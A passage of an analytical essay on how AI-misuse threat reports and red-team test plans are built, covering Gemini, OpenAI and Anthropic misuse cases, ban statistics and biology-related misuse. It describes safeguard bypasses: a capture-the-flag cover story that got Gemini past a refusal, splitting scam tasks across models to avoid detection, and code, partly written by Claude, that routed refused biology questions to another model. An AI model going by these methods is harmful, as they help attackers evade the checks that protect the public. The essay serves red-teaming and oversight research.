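|---|---|
| The seven attack types | Gemini misuse records, a public database of major cyber incidents, Mandiant's breach records, and the team's judgement |
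| The bottlenecks | Mandiant's breach records and ten experts' estimates for 13 past attacks |
| The 50 challenges | An existing private library from the company Pattern Labs |
| The difficulty levels | Expert judgement, checked against public tasks |
| The weights for individual techniques | How often attackers use them in the real world |

All seven attack types were already known by 2015. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate them with incidents such as Stuxnet (2010) and the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee (2016), which happened before attackers had chatbots. The paper also gives about 30 examples from the misuse records, such as researching a target's staff, adding encryption to malware and looking for sensitive documents in a large data store. None of these examples mentions denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks, SQL injection or cross-site scripting. Rodriguez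 and colleagues probably included these four because of older incidents, although the examples are only a small sample of the 12,000 attempts. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts for each attack type, which would settle the question.

The records had even less influence on the tests themselves. The method calls for tests that fit each bottleneck, and in practice Rodriguez and colleagues picked suitable puzzles from a library that Pattern Labs had already built. An advantage was that the puzzles were private, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. But the researchers could only choose from what somebody had already thought to turn into a puzzle.

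Misuse that doesn't fit the available kind of test can drop out of the plan even when the records contain plenty of it. Phishing, for example, appears in the misuse records, where attackers asked for more persuasive fraudulent emails, and it comes first in the basket, but writing a phishing message isn't among the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list for their 50 tests. A capture-the-flag puzzle is solved by finding a hidden text, so it can't test whether an email is convincing. To test phishing, the team would have needed people to receive the messages, or some other way to judge whether they work.

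The misuse records mainly changed which steps of the attack chain got attention. From them, Rodriguez and colleagues got examples of AI use at every step and a breakdown of which reconnaissance techniques attackers asked for most. A team that had looked only at earlier AI tests would have seen mostly exploitation. This is a sensible use of biased records, because one known case of reconnaissance is enough to show that a test of it is missing, whatever its true share of misuse.

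### What a count of attempts leaves out

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the misuse records as Gemini activity by known government-backed hacking groups. The January 2025 report they cite for this data covered more than 40 such groups from at least 20 countries, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. TechTarget reported that Google did the research during 2024. An attacker therefore appears in the data only if they used Gemini and Google connected their account to a group it already tracked. An ordinary criminal gang or a talented teenager would be missing, however much they used the model. Anthropic's 832 accounts have a different gap, since they include anyone banned for cyber misuse, but only if they left enough detail behind. This difference in selection could by itself make the two companies' rankings of techniques differ.

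Prevalence also depends on what counts as one attempt. If all 12,000 came from those groups, the average was at most about 300 per group, and a few very active groups could have determined the overall pattern. Automation makes this problem worse. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports from its threat analysts, described a group called APT45 that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that exploits worked. A few groups doing this could produce as many prompts as the entire 2024 collection. It would help to count groups as well as attempts, because heavy use by one group calls for different tests than use by many groups.

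Choosing attacks by prevalence alone would probably have excluded zero-day attacks, which few groups can carry out. Their severity and the likely benefit from AI are good reasons to keep them, and this is the strongest argument for using three criteria. But people can apply those two criteria only to attacks they have thought of. Supply-chain attacks, in which intruders tamper with software that many organisations then install, are not a separate category among the seven types, although one of them, SolarWinds, was the most expensive outlier in the experts' own estimates.

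### A cover story the puzzles couldn't test

The 50 challenges measured what the model could do, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker. A case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) shows why refusal needs its own tests.

An attacker linked to China had broken into a system and asked Gemini to find weaknesses in it. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest. The attacker later used the same excuse when asking about phishing, exploits and hidden control pages for hacked servers. An Iranian group similarly posed as students with a university project.

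The contest excuse works because the same question is harmless when a real contestant asks it. The excuse was also true of Rodriguez and colleagues' own tests, which presented hacking tasks as puzzles. Such puzzles are a fair way to measure ability, but a model that does well on them may or may not give the same help to a real intruder.

This record is more useful to a red team than a count because it contains a request the model refused, the reworded version, and an answer the model should not have given. Google reported strengthening both its classifiers and the model in response. A red team could repeat the contest excuse to check whether those changes worked, and would then need to try excuses that no attacker has yet been caught using.

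### What Google's analysts reported next

Several of the 2025 priorities remained sound. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that government-backed groups were still using Gemini heavily for reconnaissance in late 2025. One group asked it for email addresses and account credentials, and Google soon saw the same accounts targeted in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A severity criterion needs links like this because they connect a request that looks like office research to a real attack.

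Evasion was also a good choice. By May 2026, Google had examined two malware families, both used against Ukrainian organisations, that were padded with harmless code an AI model had apparently written to disguise them. One checked the daylight saving setting 32 times for no practical purpose. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that used Gemini to read the phone's screen and keep itself running, is evidence for choosing persistence. The malware evidence supports the 2025 priorities more strongly than the reconnaissance evidence does, because analysts could find it in the attackers' software. The reconnaissance finding came from the same company watching the same kinds of groups on the same service, so it would probably have been similar even if most attackers elsewhere had been doing something else.

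Exploitation changed more. In the same May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it on a large scale. It let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. The programmer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the login rule. Traditional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they can miss flaws like this, which cause no errors. Google's analysts think language models are good at finding such flaws because they can infer what the programmer intended. Google told the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

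Rodriguez and colleagues had included zero-days among the attacks they chose to cover 14 months earlier, so their choice of category was right, but their test result became outdated. A red team that saw a score of 6.25% on exploitation in 2025 and moved its effort elsewhere for two years would have missed the change. Low scores on a severe kind of attack are a reason to repeat the test with each new model, which takes little work once the puzzles exist.

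Gemini's misuse records would not have revealed this exploit, because Google doesn't believe its author used Gemini. The analysts inferred that some AI model had helped because the code included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker who deleted those would have left much less evidence, so "first" here means the first that Google recognised.

Autonomy is the largest addition to the 2025 plan. As of February 2026, Google had found a tool that advertised autonomous agents but had seen no evidence of anyone using them in real attacks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent. By May, Google had reported that a suspected Chinese group used agent-based tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. A test plan based only on Google's observations could therefore have started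 testing autonomy at least three months later than one that also used Anthropic's.

The speed of these operations is hard to reproduce in a short puzzle. The criminal group TeamPCP used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), which covered Google's September report. The group had been carrying out supply-chain attacks since March, including on LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. The simulated networks in the 2025 tests came closer to this sort of operation, but the limit of 30 commands gave an agent little room to fail, diagnose the problem and try something else. A better test would give the agent hours and count how often a person has to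 step in.

Google's statements differ on how sudden the change was. The September report called it an incremental shift, as SecurityBrief Asia noted. Ten weeks later, the company announced it under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026), on a page that also promotes its AI security products. The cases behind the November announcement are serious but few. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes one system that targeted organisations including some in the US aerospace sector, another that scanned organisations across Asia, and a third, exploit_agent, that Google found on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims. Google didn't disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into. Some of the AI-written exploits didn't work, and the tools often left recognisable traces.

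exploit_agent also points to a kind of attack between two of the 2025 categories. It studied software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers whose owners hadn't installed them yet. These flaws are no longer zero-days, since the software's maker already knows about them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, said that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. A red team could test this directly by giving a model a new update and timing how long it takes to produce a working attack on an unpatched test machine. Success or failure on a puzzle would miss the point, because what matters is whether the model finishes before most people install the update.

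Google's own lists would not be enough to produce these tests. In May, its analysts matched the AI-assisted behaviour they had observed to 13 ATT&CK entries. Nine cover research or preparation before a break-in, and none covers lateral movement, although Google had described a suspected Chinese attacker who asked Gemini for help with it in 2025. A red team that used the May list as its plan would stop testing at about the point where an attack starts to do damage.

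Profiles of individual attackers go out of date too. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that red teams imitate particular groups and add the help that AI is likely to give them. Their example is APT42, an Iranian espionage group, and they mainly describe how it deceives people. By February 2026, Google was reporting that APT42 also used Gemini to write and debug malicious tools and to research ways of exploiting software. A team still using the 2025 profile would have tested whether Gemini could help with the group's emails, but not with its code.

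## What companies publish and what they leave out

Red teams at Google and Anthropic can search their own companies' full records. Outside testers, such as those at universities or government institutes, mostly have to work from published threat reports. These cover only misuse that a company detected, investigated and decided to describe.

### OpenAI's reports since 2024

OpenAI's first threat report, in February 2024, covered hackers linked to governments. The second, that May, covered covert influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Later reports combined several kinds of cases, including scams. Since June 2026, the company has also published shorter reports, each on one or two campaigns.

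A case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) usually covers who the operators were, how the operation worked, what they got from the model, and what effect it had. One case, "Date Bait", was a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating service and connected an OpenAI model to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. They also had ChatGPT produce daily staff reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment.

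The account of how the scam worked is detailed, but the evidence of its effect is much weaker. OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't verify either figure. The evidence for a second scam, in which the operators posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, is stronger because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about it.

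OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's material spreads, from 1 to 6. Category 3, for example, means the material appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. A campaign can therefore get a high rating even if AI contributed very little to it.

OpenAI gives few totals. By October 2025, it had reported "over 40 networks", or about two a month for a service with hundreds of millions of users. These included scams and hacking as well as influence operations. A year later, the company counted 30 covert influence operations exposed in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The two totals cover different periods and kinds of misuse, so readers can't infer a trend from them. The totals also leave out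 how many accounts were involved, which the case studies tend to describe as "a cluster" or "a small set", and how many investigations never led to a published case.

OpenAI presents its cases as illustrations of how attackers use AI, and its wording suggests that it considers novelty when choosing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) includes the first case the company had seen of a Chinese operator planting long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign as new, previously unreported and unusually elaborate, and in October 2026 it reported its first operation in Category 5.

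Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and novel. One of the report's main findings is that AI itself carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the hacking operations described. But among the 832 accounts in the company's study of cyber misuse, most of the activity was preparation. Both findings can be right, because attacks run by AI were new, and choosing cases for their novelty would favor them.

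### What one provider sees

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". The operators used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to run a supposed research body called the Social Research Center. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

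They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for an unknown superior. OpenAI usually didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the exceptions as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

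If a red team ranked its tests by what these accounts did most, it would test whether ChatGPT can write a progress report. That would be a poor use of its time, although OpenAI, which put the operation in Category 5, learned a lot about the campaign from the reports. In one, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but it also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

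OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to a specific group, but according to Antoniuk it saw signs of a connection to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic linked to the operator in Bangui. If both links are right, Anthropic saw people at Politology turning talking points into radio material, while OpenAI saw them writing to their superiors. A reader of only one report would then get the wrong idea of what Politology uses AI for.

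The same gap appears in other cases, though its size varies:

| Operation | What OpenAI saw its models do | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly reports to a superior, with some forged documents and scripts | Most of the campaign material, including research by local staff |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Social media posts and logos | The institute's website and its articles |
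| Campaign against Japan's prime minister (China) | A refused request for a plan, then edits to status reports | Apparently the whole operation |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Polishing of articles, pitches to editors, social media comments | Publication of nearly 100 articles by outside outlets |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts promoting the website of the Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. The posts were a minor part of the operation, but they led OpenAI to the rest of it. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models.

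In the Japanese case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. A red team would rightly count the refusal as a pass because it tests the model, but a pass doesn't mean that anyone prevented the harm. OpenAI learned about the campaign, and about a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, because this one user edited the reports with ChatGPT. It would have no record of a colleague who did the same work in a word processor.

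Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. The scheme used several companies' models for separate jobs, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The scammers in Date Bait were easier to understand because they ran so much of their business, including staff reports, through one provider. OpenAI has said it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges, which helps when the pattern is on its own service. When the work is spread over three services, each company may see only a translation job or a request for website code. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it is only one part of the AI world and welcomed reports by Google and Anthropic that cover more of it.

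### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The most disputed threat report so far is Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign that later received the top risk score in its study of 832 accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

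Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems to check whether the same attackers have been there. Beaumont added that the techniques were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Dan Tentler, an American security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Others dismissed the report as marketing.

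The complaint about indicators was fair. Without them, a company that feared it was among the 30 targets had nothing to search for, and outside researchers couldn't compare the campaign with attacks they had seen.

Indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, however. A victim's logs show which commands ran on a machine, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent sent them. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. If an agent sends 900 commands and a person sends 100, the agent has sent 90% of the commands, but the person may have chosen the target and decided to steal the data.

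Anthropic's September 2026 report does much to address the complaint about indicators. It includes indicators of compromise for several operations, such as attackers' internet addresses and the Telegram groups they used, and it names their malware. In one case, Russian-speaking spies broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which provides outside evidence for that part of the account. The new indicators come from other operations, so they don't help anyone check the 2025 campaign.

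Outsiders occasionally get direct evidence of what the AI did. Bot Mutiny summarises a BleepingComputer report on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Claude agents against South Korean banks and left folders open on the internet. Researchers found Claude Code session histories in the folders, records that normally only the attacker and Anthropic would have. Such finds make it harder to dismiss reports of attacks run by AI agents as marketing, but they depend on the attacker being careless.

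Anthropic now writes that GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. This is good evidence that the method doesn't require a government's resources, but it doesn't show what share of attackers use it, because a single case in each class would make the statement true.

### Why ban totals can rise without more misuse

The total number of banned accounts isn't biased by which cases a company chooses to publish, since the company can count every account it closes. But the total depends on how hard the company looks for misuse and how quickly it acts.

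Suppose a fraudster opens a new account as soon as the old one is banned. If the company takes 30 days to catch each account, it bans this person 6 times in 180 days. If better detection cuts that to 3 days, it bans the same person 60 times. The fraudster has had an account throughout in both cases, so there may be no more fraud than before, yet the ban total has risen tenfold. (If the extra trouble makes the fraudster give up, bans will eventually fall, and that would be a success.)

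Human investigations have a different problem, which is that staff time limits the count. Suppose 1,000 malicious networks are active and a team can investigate 20 a year. If new software lets the team investigate 60, the number of exposed networks triples, even if the number of active networks has fallen to 500. As long as there are more networks than the team can handle, the count measures the team's capacity and is almost no guide to the amount of misuse. This could easily happen, because OpenAI's investigators already use AI agents and Codex, the company's coding tool, to get through more work.

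Some attackers hardly appear in ban totals. Software connects to a model with an API key, a code that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month to attack political parties and media organisations in Europe, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners. A company can cancel a stolen key, but the account behind it belongs to a victim, so a month of hacking might add nothing to the number of banned accounts.

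A company could make its totals easier to interpret by publishing when it introduced new detectors, how many investigators it has, and how long it typically takes to ban an account after its first misuse. For example, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 should be interpreted differently if the typical time to a ban fell from weeks to hours than if it stayed the same.

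### What security companies left out

Cybersecurity companies published threat reports long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured what those reports omit. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) examined how often commercial reports dealt with attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

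Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed such an attack. It was the main subject of 22 and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it in passing. Only 8 commercial reports followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Yet Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

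Maschmeyer and his co-authors attribute the gap to how security companies make money. A public report is partly an advertisement for private reports and protection services. They used public statements, earlier research and an interview with one industry researcher to identify three things that make a case attractive to publish: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a well-known attacker. An attack on a small charity often has none of these. The charity probably can't afford the company's services, and its defences may be so weak that the attacker needs only a simple fake login page.

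The 13% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the true share of attacks aimed at civil society and so nobody can tell from the figure alone whether it is too low. The study acknowledges that many of the independent centres exist to research threats to activists, so they aren't a neutral comparison either. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which supplied the three cases that the team examined in detail.

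Those cases provide better evidence because they let the team compare what an attacker did with what companies wrote about that attacker. APT28 is a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society. But only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only 2 made it a priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports are different measures, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

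Five commercial reports on another group, Tropic Trooper, described its attacks on governments and companies, but none mentioned civil society. Yet the technical list in one of them, by Trend Micro, included a web address containing "tibetnews", which pointed to attacks on Tibetans. Trend Micro left these out of its written account, perhaps because nobody noticed what the address meant. This is a reason for testers to read the technical lists as well as the case studies.

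### Whether AI companies have the same incentives

Security companies write about attacks on their current or prospective customers, while AI companies write about criminals who used their own products. When an AI company publishes a case, it advertises its investigators but also admits that its model helped, or at least that somebody tried to make it help. It may therefore favor cases that it stopped early, in which the model refused or added little.

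The companies' general conclusions suit their interests. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and don't gain novel offensive capability from its models, which makes its product seem safer. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which supports its wider case for strong safeguards. AI improved a great deal in the nearly one year between the reports, so both conclusions could have been right when they were published. But each company also chose the cases it based its conclusion on.

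Two campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 show how a company's own interests may affect what it publishes. Operators linked to China had tried to stir up opposition to American data centres by playing on existing worries about energy prices, and a second group had falsely claimed a breach of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no sign that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. It said the campaign mattered because it targeted AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. That is a legitimate reason to publish, but OpenAI also needs data centres. It might not have published a campaign that had as little effect but was aimed at something unrelated to its business, such as a fishing treaty.

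The gap that Maschmeyer and his co-authors found doesn't seem to have carried over in full to AI companies' reports. OpenAI has described Chinese efforts to silence dissidents, surveillance is one of the seven areas in Anthropic's September report, and both companies report scams against ordinary people. But the preference for unusual methods and well-known attackers probably has carried over. A man who uses a chatbot to write hundreds of threatening messages to a former partner is using no new technique and has no government backing or famous victim. Such cases could be common and still never appear in a threat report.

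### What an outside tester can use

One well-documented case is enough to show that a method exists, and testers can often reproduce it. To test the method used in the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a red team can connect an agent to hacking tools on a test network and see how far it gets. The team doesn't need to know who the attackers were or whether Claude did 60% or 90% of the work. If the agent gets through the network, the method works, whether or not Anthropic's report is accurate.

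The details of a case also help testers design tests. For a scam like Date Bait, a tester could ask for the adverts, the receptionist's lines, the translations and the staff report in separate conversations, since the dating-app case shows that no single exchange need look suspicious. Someone with access to several companies' models could split the jobs between those models, which may be harder for a red team inside one company to arrange. Based on the Japanese case, a tester could also ask for a campaign plan and, if the model refuses, ask it to edit the campaign's status report and check whether it connects the two requests.

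Testers should not use the number of published cases to decide how many tests to give each kind of misuse. A company that describes six influence operations and two scams may have more investigators working on influence operations, or it may have left out other scams because they were too ordinary. Testers have to estimate how common each kind of misuse is from other evidence, such as victim surveys or police reports, which also have gaps.

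Missing cases are even easier to misread. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking. The safeguards may well be the reason, but it could also be that fewer people had access to the models or that those who misused them were better at hiding it. A tester with access should try the attacks from the published cases on these models too, because a more capable model could do more damage if the safeguards failed.

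## Five biology cases and the misuse that leaves little trace

Statisticians faced the problem of missing cases in the Second World War, when they had to infer how bombers were shot down from the bombers that returned.

### Bullet holes in returning bombers

Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out how to find a plane's weak points from the damage on planes that came back. His wartime memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), include an invented example in which 400 bombers fly a mission and 359 return with a total of 202 hits.

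| Part of the plane | Share of surface area | Hits expected from area | Hits found | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 54 | 39 | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 70 | 78 | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 31 | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 47 | 54 | 2% |

If bullets land on each part in proportion to its area, the engines should have about 54 of the 202 hits on the returning planes, but they have only 39. Engine hits are scarce because planes hit there tended not to return. So the fuselage having twice as many holes as the engines doesn't show that it needs extra armour more.

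To get the last column, Wald first estimated the chance *q* that a plane survives any single hit. He assumed that earlier hits don't weaken a plane, so a plane due to take two hits survives with probability *q*², one due to take three with *q*³, and so on. Of the returning planes, 240 had no hits, 68 had one, 29 had two, 12 had three and 10 had four. Dividing each group by its chance of survival gives the number of planes that the enemy hit that many times, and these must add up to the 160 planes that didn't come through untouched:

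68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. This is the same kind of correction as dividing recorded cases of misuse by their detection probability. For each part, Wald then multiplied 0.85 by the share of hits found there and divided the result by the share expected there. For the engines, 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61, so a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time.

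The calculation works only because Wald knew how many planes had set out and took as known where bullets would land. He couldn't have learned either from the holes, and he was explicit about the second. If every hole in the returning planes were in one part, the enemy might never have hit the other parts, or every hit there might have been fatal. The returning planes would look the same either way. He suggested working out where bullets would land from the known spread of the enemy's guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they struck.

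The popular version of the story, in which Wald tells the generals to armour the engines, goes beyond the evidence. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no advice to the military. The best support for the story is a later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

An AI company's record is the opposite of Wald's, because it shows the attackers its defences caught and not those who got through. The company is also worse off than Wald was, because it doesn't know how many attackers tried or how they divide their efforts among kinds of misuse. If its files contain no expert who patiently disguised weapons work as medicine, either there are no such people or they all got through. Planted tests are the closest thing it has to dummy bullets.

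### What Anthropic found

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries because the people involved are working scientists and it does "not assert that they intended harm".

One case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform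 that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The virus project also continued, and Claude later helped edit its research outputs.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data and edit the write-up. Anthropic judged that the research was at a very early stage but probably involved a laboratory with physical access to the virus.

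In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis and experimental design. The same account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Anthropic's classifiers let the grant application through because the research focused on weakening the virus, though Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

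The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new variants, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

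| Case | How it came to light | Did classifiers block it? | Model | Anthropic's estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | A blocked request | Yes, though later editing got through | Not named | None given |
| Bird flu | Not stated | Not on the weaker models used | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Limited, mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses | Not stated, but logins matched those of a banned group of accounts | No | Claude Opus 5 | None given |
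| Venoms | Not stated | Mostly not | Not named | None given |
| Redesigned toxins | Not stated | Mostly not | Not named | None given |

The only estimate of uplift comes from the case with the weakest models, where one would expect the least uplift. "Clerical" also understates help that included study design. Anthropic gives no estimate for the orthopoxvirus grant, even though a much stronger model supplied the hypothesis. Drafting a grant in an hour saves an expert a lot of time, but the slow part of such research is the laboratory work, so nobody can judge the danger from the time saved.

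Location also seems to have strongly affected who got caught. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for breaking its rules on biology. Common Dreams quotes an NBC News report that in every case Anthropic suspected ties to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate hiding of location and identity, or both. A scientist in Boston who did the same toxin work under her own name would have broken no regional rule. So the five cases can't show whether this kind of work is more common in banned countries than in permitted ones.

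### Open malice and ordinary-looking science

Someone who openly asks a chatbot for help with mass killing is easy to catch. Anthropic argues that people this open are often unsophisticated, because a skilled attacker knows that companies are watching and keeps to requests that could pass for medical work. A record of biological threats that included only people who stated their intentions would therefore consist mostly of the least capable attackers.

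The user may not even know what the work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who helped run it before he defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after promotion to an inner circle. The others wrote without malice, so no classifier could have detected any in their writing.

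This argument is right, but relying on it is risky. If a lack of visible malice can indicate sophistication, every honest virologist resembles a sophisticated attacker. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model, 10 of them for disguised weapons work, and a detector flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of everyone else. It flags 9 people doing weapons work and about 1,000 who are not, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. These numbers are invented, but any realistic version has the same problem because honest biologists vastly outnumber the others.

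Anthropic therefore concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard for advanced biology. It wants to offer the most capable help through programmes for trusted users, where it checks who someone is and where they work. A red team would then also have to test whether a person with a false affiliation can get in.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

Zero data retention means that an AI provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms can have good reasons to want it. The chikungunya platform also used it, and Anthropic believes it did so to hide content.

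A classifier can still check each message as it arrives and block it. The platform's customers evidently ran into such blocks, since its developers discussed how sensitive customers were to them. But afterwards nobody can reread the conversation, connect it to one from three weeks earlier, or search old traffic for a pattern that investigators have only just learned to spot. This matters most for slow projects made up of harmless-looking steps, such as the bird flu researcher's work, which makes sense as a programme only when someone reads weeks of it together.

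Under zero data retention, misuse that the classifier lets through has almost no chance of being recorded. Ten attempts and ten thousand attempts would both leave no cases, so dividing the number of cases by the detection probability can't recover the number of attempts. A company can at least publish how much of its traffic is under zero data retention, so that readers know how large the gap in the records is.

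Anthropic learned as much as it did because the platform's developers were careless. They used Claude for their own programming through ordinary accounts, outside the zero-retention channel, and wrote about their customers there. After the May bans, the scientists who used the platform kept accessing Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biology safely. Retention would close part of the gap in its records, but customers would have somewhat less privacy, and attackers who rely on zero retention would have a reason to switch providers.

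### Refusals that send people elsewhere

The chikungunya platform's developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. They also wrote an automatic check that failed if a sensitive biology question reached Claude. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of this code because the developers had described the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't name the other model or disclose whether it answered.

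The bird flu researcher stayed with Claude but ended up on its weaker models, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic counts this as a success, and in part it is, since those models can't do expert-level biology. But Anthropic has a case to describe only because the researcher stayed. If the researcher had moved to another company's model, Anthropic would have seen a few blocked requests and then no further activity, and it could easily have concluded that the researcher had been deterred.

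Testing only the newest model would miss both routes. Red teams should also test the older and smaller models that the company still sells, because protection is only as strong as the least guarded model that is good enough for the job. That protection can change without anyone intending it. The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, and each new generation of small models will be better at biology than the last. The fallback code suggests a different test, in which a tester asks Claude for the software around a harmful project without mentioning the biology.

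### A sweep of 35 projects

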